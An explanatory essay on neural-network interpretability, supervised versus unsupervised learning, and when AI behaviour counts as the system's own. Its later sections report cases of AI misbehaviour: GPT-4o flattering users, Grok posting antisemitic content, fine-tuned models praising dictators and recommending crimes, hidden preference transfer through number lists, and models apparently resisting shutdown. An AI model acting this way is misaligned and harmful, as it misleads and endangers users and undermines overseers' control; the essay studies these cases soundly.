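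Other researchers have found some support for this. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as it does specially trained features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron helps produce the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the man who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to do two unrelated jobs if judged by what activates it, but its effect is the same in both cases.

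Not all sceptics dispute these measurements. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't really conflict, because researchers can name what a neuron does without understanding how the whole model works.

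Researchers also risk finding explanations that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against alternatives. Nanda and colleagues had a clear prediction to test because the formulas specify exactly what the neurons should compute. A description such as "responds to ideas of home" is much easier to fit to whatever researchers find.

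### From neurons to a decision

Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave a lot about a network unexplained. In the network that adds, 44 neurons belong to the circle with jumps of 14. Someone could correctly label all of them, and the neurons for the other four circles, without realising that the network adds. Explaining why it answers 13 requires knowing how the neurons' outputs combine.

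Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, and researchers find active neurons that represent missed payments and a particular part of town. They then know that the model detected both in the application, but not whether the address counted against the applicant, or whether the model would have recommended refusal without it. To find out, they need to change the address, or the neurons that represent it, and see whether the recommendation changes.

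Changing one neuron at a time may not reveal much, because a neuron may contribute to an answer that other neurons would have produced without it. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

The connections between neurons can also mislead researchers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses connections that look important in the weights but are useless or even harmful to the model's behaviour. Two parts of a network may be strongly linked but never active at the same time, so the link does nothing. A researcher who read the weights like code would wrongly assign that link a role.

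A network also uses many neurons to produce an answer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as "sparse", meaning that only a few matter at a time. In the one model they used to measure this, keeping just 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by only 2.9%. That is still 320 neurons per layer for every token (a word or part of a word), so a 100-token answer from a model with, say, 40 layers would involve more than a million neuron activations.

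inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Cammarata may still be right that most of them have one job each. But larger models would then need longer explanations, and somebody has to decide what to leave out.

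Partial knowledge can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. They also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Testing only the model's answers could easily have missed this.

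For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand neural networks fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) sets out new priorities, which include monitoring models for bad behaviour and finding the causes of particular incidents. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers have relied on that written reasoning to catch problems, and the less of it there is, the more they need to learn from the model's internal activity.

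## How much people specify in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

The network that learned to add was given the right answer for every training pair, but those answers didn't include the circles and cosines it used in its method. This fits poorly with the popular view that supervised systems repeat patterns people gave them, while unsupervised systems find their own.

Supervised learning trains a system on labelled examples. Unsupervised learning trains it on unlabelled examples, to find structure in them. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error, with a reward for good results. Müller states a version of the popular view when he writes that an unsupervised system "tries to find patterns by itself", and that nobody may have known about these patterns or be able to explain them. He also thinks opacity is especially likely in the less supervised kinds of learning.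 If that were right, we could estimate from the number of labels roughly how much of a system's behaviour came from people and how well they could hope to understand it.

Labels carry a lot of human judgment. Someone who marks 10,000 emails as spam or legitimate makes 10,000 decisions about what a filter should do. But people supply more than labels, and what else they supply matters even in the simplest unsupervised task.

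### Four customers, two groups

A common use of unsupervised learning is clustering, which means dividing examples into groups whose members resemble each other. Suppose an online shop wants to divide four customers into two groups. It describes each customer with a pair of numbers, the weeks since their last order and the number of items they have sent back: (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 0) and (4, 3). Nobody tells the computer which customers belong together. It follows a standard rule and picks the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups.

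If the computer divides the customers by weeks, (0, 0) and (0, 3) form one group, with its centre at (0, 1.5), and the other two customers form the second. Each point is 1.5 from its group's centre, so the squared distances add up to 4 × 1.5² = 9. If it divides them by items returned, each point is 2 from its centre and the total is 4 × 2² = 16. Every other way of making two groups also gives a total above 9. The computer therefore separates recent customers from lapsed ones.

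Now suppose the shop records the time in fortnights. The 4s become 2s, and nothing else changes.

| Customers divided by | Cost in weeks | Cost in fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Time since last order | 9 | 9 |
| Items returned | 16 | 4 |

The best-scoring grouping now separates customers who return items from those who don't, although the customers' behavior hasn't changed and nobody has added labels.

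To address this problem, analysts often rescale the measurements to have the same spread. With these four customers, rescaling gives the two groupings exactly the same score, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. People also chose which two facts to record and asked for two groups. The score can't determine how many groups there should be, because four groups of one customer each would always get the best possible score. After the computer produces the groups, somebody has to look at them and decide that one of them means "lapsed".

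With a million customers and hundreds of measurements, nobody could foresee the groups, and some of them might be real discoveries. Müller describes a project that analysed continuous monitoring data from premature babies. Hospitals used to throw most of this data away. The researchers found patterns that appeared before any symptoms of potentially fatal conditions. Medical experts supervised the work, and people had already decided to measure blood oxygen and heart signals.

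### What the data leave open

The shop's data fit either grouping, so the choice between them had to come from something other than the data. Similarly, the starting values determined whether the model y = a × x + b gave 13.2 or 12.6. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

Every learning method has a built-in way of generalising. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) cites David Wolpert's 1996 No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that a system can't generalise without one, and that no single way is best for every problem. Many image networks, for instance, have convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detector at every position. Such a network can recognise a cat in the left corner of a photograph after training only on cats in the right corner, because its engineers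 decided before training that position should mostly not matter.

In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that unsupervised learning could find the basic factors behind a set of data. Photographs of a room, for instance, vary with the lighting, the camera's position and the objects present. A "disentangled" representation would keep these factors separate, so that changing the lighting would change only the part of the representation that stood for lighting. If a machine could learn this from photographs alone, it would be a very good example of a system finding its own patterns.

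Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised learning cannot recover the separate factors behind data without inductive biases. For example, suppose a computer sees thousands of rectangles, drawn by someone who picked each width and height independently. Another person could have produced the same pictures by independently picking an area and an elongation (the width divided by the height). If the logarithms of the widths and heights follow bell curves with the same spread, the two procedures produce the same rectangles in the same proportions, so the computer cannot tell from the pictures which one was used.

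But the two descriptions separate different factors. Doubling the width of a 2-by-2 square changes both its area, from 4 to 8, and its elongation, from 1 to 2. A system that separates width from height therefore mixes area with elongation, and the pictures don't show which pair of factors the person who drew them had in mind.

The theorem applies to any data that come from two or more independent factors, not just to rectangles. Infinitely many other sets of factors would produce the same data, each thoroughly mixed up with the original set. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out that this holds even with an infinite supply of examples, whereas some simple supervised methods would then be certain to get arbitrarily close to the right answer.

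The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. Real photographs have a lot of structure, and a method whose bias suits that structure may find the factors people care about. If it does, it succeeds partly because somebody chose a suitable bias or happened to have one.

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. Most of the sets were simple pictures of things like shapes and cars. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the models' scores, on average. Method and main setting, which controls how heavily training favors separating the factors, together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. With a lucky seed, a model trained with a bad setting could often outscore one that had a good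 setting but an unlucky seed.

Someone using these methods on new data would want to keep the lucky runs, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. Settings that had scored well on one data set did at least as well as a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials, compared with about half expected by chance. People also had to choose how to measure disentanglement, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version, reports that this choice can change which models count as disentangled.

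These experiments used small images and methods from before 2019, so they may be weak evidence of how today's larger models perform. The theorem applies to models of any size.

### The grass beside the road

Supervised learning can also find things that nobody pointed out. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was in a Humvee driven by a neural network when it approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel.

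The version of the network that Pomerleau described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* had about 5,000 weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Software shrank each camera image to 960 pixels and fed it to five neurons, which fed 30 outputs ranging from a sharp left turn to a sharp right turn. To train the network, a person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles an hour while the computer paired each image with the driver's steering direction. Because the driver stayed near the middle of the road, the network would not have learned to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau therefore had the computer shift each image sideways to make 14 more and adjust the steering direction to match.

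The labels were only steering directions and didn't indicate what a road was or which parts of the image mattered. But a network trained on a two-lane highway developed detectors for the yellow line down the centre and the white line at the right edge. On single-lane roads, the neurons came to respond to the road's edges or to road-shaped areas. A programmer using the older approach would have had to decide that the lines mattered and write code to find them.

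Some of the features the networks learned to use were less helpful. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau examined a network trained on a stretch of highway less than two miles long. Grass ran along the left the whole way and formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the camera image. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle and the more the vehicle needed to steer right. The network relied heavily on the size of this triangle and made little use of the centre of the image. On a bridge, a guardrail replaced the grass. Pomerleau tested the network on 180 images and found that its steering error more than doubled on the 32 that showed a guardrail.

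This could have happened even if every label was correct. The labels recorded which way the driver steered but not why, and along those two miles the grass predicted the steering as well as anything else did.

Pomerleau first tried adding random speckles to the training images, a common way to stop a network from relying on accidental details. The speckles hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more. He then randomly added and removed patches that looked roughly like guardrails or passing cars, mostly near the edges of the image. After that, the network steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the others. He could choose this fix because he had found out what the network was following.

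The thesis also has evidence for the popular view. In one test, a network drove an average of 1.6 centimetres to the right of the centre line. The person who had trained it drove 4 centimetres to the right, apparently from slightly misjudging where the middle of the vehicle was. Pomerleau concluded that the network had picked up the trainer's bias. Supervised learning can therefore copy people's habits, including ones they did not mean to teach.

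Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model gets its answers from something that happens to accompany them in the training data. The network that sorted medical images using stray non-medical information had learned a shortcut. Shortcuts like that are hard to notice because a model that relies on one can still be right most of the time. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 scans from a cancer centre, where 900 of the patients have tumours, and 1,000 from a screening clinic, where 100 do. Each scanner leaves its own mark in the corner of the image. A network that uses only the mark, reporting a tumour for every scan from the cancer centre and for none from the clinic, will be correct for 1,800 of the 2,000 patients.

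That is 90%, and the network would score about the same on new scans from the same two places. But it would miss all 100 tumours at the screening clinic, where finding them matters most. At a third hospital with a different scanner, it would have no basis for its predictions.

A network given the same labels might instead learn something useful. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that one trained on old mammograms might learn to recognise signs of future cancer that doctors don't know about. In both cases, people supply only a diagnosis for each image, and training finds something that predicts it.

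### Text that comes with its own answers

Language models fit the popular view poorly. In the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next word in a text, and the text itself provides the answers. The sentence "The ferry leaves at noon on Sundays", for example, gives six words to predict, each from the words before it. This method, called self-supervised learning, lets developers train on trillions of words without paying anyone to label them.

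Some people count this as unsupervised learning because nobody labeled the text. Others count it as supervised because training compares each prediction with a correct answer, as it does in the one-weight model. The training is the same under either name, but on the popular view the name would decide whether the model finds its own patterns or repeats what people gave it.

Nearly every answer at this stage is a word that some person chose to write, so the training data contain far more human decisions than any collection of labelled photographs. But whoever wrote the sentence about the ferry was telling passengers when to turn up, not deciding what a chatbot should do. Developers choose the text and the objective, but they rarely decide what the model should learn from a particular sentence.

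Later stages add supervised and reinforcement learning. If someone asks a model to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue, a model that has completed only the first stage might continue with a list of similar questions, because worksheets on the web contain such lists. Developers next train it on selected good answers, which is supervised learning, and then reward its better answers, which is reinforcement learning. For a question like this, the reward often comes from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so the reinforcement learning itself involves some supervised learning. For sums or computer code, a program can often check the result without a person judging it.

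The chatbot may have learned its facts about the sky in the first stage, its habit of answering in the second and its cheerful tone in the third. Developers can reasonably guess which stage produced broad habits like these, but every stage changes the same weights, and training on one narrow task can change behaviour on other tasks.

### Go with and without human games

The game of Go provides a more direct test of how much human examples matter, because DeepMind, Google's AI company, built one program that learned from them and another that did not. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned entirely by playing itself, according to Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017).

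Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes in the board position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. A search program then uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually favours stronger moves than the network did. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search raised it to 60%, training changes the weights so that the network will give that move a higher probability next time. After the game, training also moves the network's estimates of who would win towards the actual result, and the improved network makes later searches better.

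So training does use a target for every move, much as supervised learning does, but the program produces the targets itself. The boundaries between the kinds of learning are not sharp. Marcus suggests calling this "self-supervised" too, and Müller classifies reinforcement learning as semi-supervised, a term that usually means learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

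This famous score exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two architectural improvements each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and had some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

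The researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games alone. This network predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The human examples helped at first but then seem to have limited how well the network could play.

During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard sequences of moves that human players use in the corners of the board, and later came to prefer new variations on them. Nobody had given it either the old sequences or the new ones. It learned about "ladders", which are long chains of captures, surprisingly late, although human beginners study them early.

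DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go they did supply. They gave the program the rules and a precise way of scoring finished games, and they arranged its input as a 19-by-19 grid to match the board. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a position means, so the program could learn from each position in eight orientations.

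Marcus thinks this list leaves out the most important items. DeepMind's programmers built the search into the system, and nothing in the training could have produced it. They also gave the network convolutional layers, which suit a game where similar patterns appear all over the board. Most of the team knew Go well, and one member, Fan Hui, had been European champion. An earlier DeepMind system learned Atari video games from the pixels, the score and the available joystick moves, with no rules and no search. Marcus suspects it would have failed at Go. He doesn't test this, but if he is right, AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because people built more into it than into the Atari system.

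AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it no guidance on good moves, not even a list of features like the one in Samuel's draughts program, but they built in plenty of expert knowledge about how to learn a board game. The claim that it was "given only the rules" is accurate about its knowledge of Go, but misleading if it suggests that anyone with a rulebook and a computer could have done the same.

People also chose the reward, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A win by half a point therefore earned the same reward as a win by fifty, and a program rewarded for its margin of victory would probably have played differently. Choosing a reward is easy in Go because the rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games without hurting anyone. No such rules determine which explanation of why the sky is blue is best, so reinforcement learning for chatbots has to rely on human judgment,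 either through people's preferences or through a test that somebody wrote.

### Amount, kind and opacity

The four kinds of learning differ less in how much people specify than in what they specify.

| Kind of learning | Example | Answers for particular cases | Other choices people make | Left to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Pomerleau's vehicle | A steering direction for each image | Where to drive, how to vary the images | What in the image to steer by |
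| Unsupervised | The shop's customers | None | Measurements, units, number of groups | Who belongs with whom |
| Self-supervised | First stage of a language model | The next word, written for another purpose | Which text to use, what to predict | Whatever helps to predict it |
| Reinforcement | AlphaGo Zero | None from people | Rules, reward, method of search | Which moves lead to a win |

We can't add these up to get a single amount of human control. One wrong label among 10,000 emails will probably make no difference to a spam filter, whereas a mistake in a reward can affect everything the system learns. A developer who uses reinforcement learning makes fewer decisions about particular cases, but each remaining decision affects more of what the system learns, and its effects are harder to predict. Someone labelling emails sees some of the cases the filter is supposed to handle, while DeepMind's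 engineers could not have listed the positions that their reward would affect.

How opaque a model is depends much more on its size and how its parts combine than on the kind of learning that produced it. The one-weight model came from supervised learning and is completely transparent, while a large image classifier trained in the same way is not. The grouping of the shop's customers is unsupervised, and anyone can check it by hand. Samuel's program and AlphaGo Zero both learned by trial, but Samuel could print out and read his program's short list of weights, while nobody can read AlphaGo Zero's weights like that.

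Less supervision makes a system's answers harder to check, and Müller's remark that it makes opacity worse is better understood this way. When examples have labels, developers can count the model's mistakes on the ones they held back from training. The shop has no list of correct customer groups to compare with, so it is hard even to say what a mistake would be. But whether a result is any good is a separate question from how the system arrived at it. Pomerleau had a correct steering direction for every image and still had to study the network to learn that it was following the grass.

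The network that DeepMind trained on human games had the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's. A strong player would probably recognise more of its moves, because it had learned them from people, but its weights would be no easier to understand.

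## When a behaviour counts as the system's own

No programmer told AlphaGo Zero where to play, so people naturally call its moves its own. They say something similar when a chatbot flatters its users or praises Hitler. The phrase matters more in these cases, because a company that says "the AI did it by itself" is also saying that nobody at the company did it.

Calling a behaviour the system's own can mean at least four things. The behaviour may be unforeseen or unintended. It may be uninstructed, meaning that no rule, request or training example called for it. Or it may be something an agent did for reasons, as someone leaves a party early because they have a train to catch.

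A behaviour can be unforeseen, unintended or uninstructed without being all three. DeepMind's engineers did not foresee AlphaGo Zero's winning moves, but they did want it to win. A company that releases a spam filter with a known error rate foresees that it will block some innocent messages, though it doesn't want that. When Pomerleau's network swerved at the bridge, nobody had foreseen the swerve, wanted it, or given the network an example that called for it. The swerve had a cause, probably that the grass had gone, but the network only turned images into steering directions, so it had no reason of its own to swerve. A landslide can also be unforeseen, unintended and uninstructed, so being all three isn't enough to make a behaviour the system's own.

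### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a much lower standard for agency than having reasons. They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules that govern how its state changes. They call it a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, whether or not it has free will or a mind. People can judge such an agent by setting a threshold, such as the share of legitimate messages a spam filter may block, and checking whether the agent stays within it.

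Whether something meets this standard depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. In 1961 Donald Michie described a machine, made of about 300 matchboxes, that learned noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move, took beads out after a loss and added more after a win. The machine counts as adaptable to someone who sees only the results of many games, because its play changes, but not to someone who can also see the beads and the operator's instructions, because it follows one fixed procedure.

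This is reasonable for deciding how to deal with a program whose code we can't see. It is less helpful for deciding who did something, because publishing the program's code shouldn't change the answer.

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, keeps the traditional standard for action: somebody acts only if their mental states, including an intention to act, cause an outward event that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except having the mental states. But she doesn't consider them neutral, like sticks and stones, because their designers set them up to respond in certain ways.

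Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She says the same of a program that breaks into computers and learns better ways to do it, until its makers no longer know exactly how it works. In her view, their ignorance "makes no difference", except that they are doing something risky.

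The landmine is a favourable example because its makers designed it to explode under anyone's weight. It did what they intended, even though they hadn't thought of the particular person who stepped on it. A navigation program that began insulting drivers would be harder to describe this way, because its makers' intentions would explain why the program existed but not why it insulted anyone.

Johnson's argument that computers can never be moral agents also has a gap. She says the intention to act comes from human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious, and that we can't know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles that freedom in the way that matters. This is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but it doesn't rule it out.

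The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Floridi and Sanders separate being a moral agent from being responsible, and they deliberately avoid asking whether machines have mental states. So neither side gives grounds for saying that a computer has acted for reasons. They differ more over the effects of calling a computer an agent. Johnson fears that doing so separates the computer's behaviour from the people who made and used it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

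### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the written instructions that a developer places before a conversation. If so, whoever changed the prompt intended the behaviour, although the company did not.

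In July Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts much of the blame on users. xAI later said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that a code update on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of deprecated instructions and was live for 16 hours.

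"Deprecated" means that programmers no longer meant to use the instructions, but somebody had written them. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". They also required it to work out the tone of a post, reflect it in the reply, and be engaging. xAI said the instructions had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances.

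Anyone who knew that people post hateful things on X could have predicted that telling the model to match their tone would cause trouble. The cause was also fairly easy to find, because instructions are in plain English and engineers can compare what the model writes with and without them. Outsiders have had to rely on xAI's own investigation, although the company said it would publish the new prompt.

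The Decoder reports that xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model. But a prompt affects the output only through the model's weights, so another model with the same instructions might have answered a hateful post with a mild joke, or refused to answer. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too.

### GPT-4o's rewards

GPT-4o flattered people without anyone having to write an instruction telling it to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model, which ran ChatGPT at the time. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.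 The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

A made-up example shows how such a change can matter. Suppose a frank answer gets 8 points from the older signals and a flattering one gets 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the user ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.9 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery, even if the person who raised the percentage never thought about flattery.

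OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written guidelines for models discouraged it. But none of its checks before release tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new model felt "slightly off", while a trial with a small number of users went well. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the user trial, and later called this "the wrong call".

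The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. That version gave more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. We can't tell from this which part did, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to weaken the main reward signal. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had referred more vaguely to desirable qualities with "unintended side effects".

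### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for computer code with code that contains security flaws. They found by accident that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and they called this emergent misalignment. The rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes such models praising dictators and recommending crimes.

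Researchers located the cause by changing the training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had asked for as educational material. The flawed code alone therefore could not explain the effect, and it seemed to matter that the assistant was giving it to someone who hadn't asked for it.

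The researchers meant to produce a model that wrote insecure code. The model also recommended crimes, which they had not intended, and no example contained an instruction to do so. They were the first to report this behaviour, so it is unclear how they could have predicted it.

Researchers at OpenAI soon found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When a user asked the car-maintenance model for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a reward is only a score, with no malicious text to copy.

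Researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that they named "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original model, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models gave malicious answers less often. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of similar features in four open models by searching a sample of a million web documents. The texts that matched the features were often about villains and domination. On this explanation, the hostility came from stories that people wrote long before anyone collected the insecure code.

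Nadaf tested the idea in a smaller model by blocking a related group of internal patterns throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, while blocking random patterns changed nothing. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In Nadaf's runs, educational code produced at least as many misaligned answers as insecure code did, so the original contrast between the two may not hold for every model.

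*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning simply wears away a model's safety training. That fits poorly with a result from Wang and colleagues, who saw about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this is ordinary generalisation. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the model's internal representation. The closer the question, the more harmful the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no consistent pattern of this kind in ordinary models told to act evil, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't just switch on an evil character. Changing the format of the training examples, but not their content, also changed the results a great deal.

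Some of the misalignment may come from how researchers measure it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unusual tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) described the reason for such broad generalisation as still "contested".

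A result from Wang and colleagues comes closest of all these to an agent acting for reasons. Some of their models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and after being trained to give bad answers, they sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. But a model that has learned to imitate villains will also write what villains think, and a model's account of how it adds two numbers can be wrong. Gupta and colleagues give a similar warning about models that seemed to resist being shut down. Later work attributed much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

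### A liking for owls

Researchers can see that something is wrong with insecure code by reading it, but the training data in a study by Alex Cloud and colleagues, also from 2025, looked meaningless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the method. Cloud's team tells one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal such as cats or owls, and has it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student becomes more likely to name the teacher's, though it was never given the instruction and the data don't mention animals. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

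The transfer worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and failed between models that had started training from different random weights. The model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point might matter. Suppose its output is a × b, and a also sets the strength of its preference for owls. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 1. Raising the teacher's a to 2 strengthens its preference for owls and raises its output from 1 to 2. If the student is then trained until its output is also 2, both its weights rise to about 1.41, so its preference for owls gets stronger too.

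A student whose weights both start at −1 also has a number of 1, so it looks the same from outside. But the same training moves both weights to about −1.41, and the student's preference for owls falls.

Later work found that the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared origin, but the effect is much stronger when they have one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. When teacher and student were copies of one small model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

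Tang and colleagues also found that the numbers weren't entirely meaningless. In one family of models, lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number passed on 40% to 92% of the effect. Tang and colleagues got the effect without LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, although the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to it.

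People gave the teacher model its strong preference for owls, chose the student model and decided to train it on the teacher's output. Before 2025 they had little reason to expect that lists of numbers could pass on the preference. Removing every mention of owls from the output would have seemed a sensible precaution.

### Are these ordinary faults?

An engineer might call all these cases ordinary faults. Grok had the wrong instructions, GPT-4o had a badly balanced reward and a missing test, and the other models had bad training data. Willison (2025), a programmer, compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service failure, except that the fault was a "personality bug". Engineers could also fix these faults without treating the system as an agent. xAI removed the instructions, OpenAI restored the old model, and Wang and colleagues reversed the effects of training on insecure code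 with about 200 good examples.

This view is right that none of the cases requires an agent with reasons, but calling them ordinary is less convincing. An engineer who reads a faulty line in a payroll program can usually see that it is wrong. The model trained on insecure code learned its task well, so tests of its code would have missed the hostile answers, and nobody reading the lists of numbers would have detected the preference for owls. The engineer's description fits Grok's instructions and GPT-4o's missing test much better.

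### What "by itself" leaves out

| Case | Foreseen? | Intended? | Instructed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May | Perhaps, by whoever changed the prompt | By that person, at least in part | Yes |
| Grok, July | Apparently not, but the wording gave warning | No, according to xAI | In part |
| GPT-4o | As a known risk | No | No, but rewarded |
| Insecure code | No | No | No |
| Lists of numbers | No | Only in the teacher | Only in the teacher |

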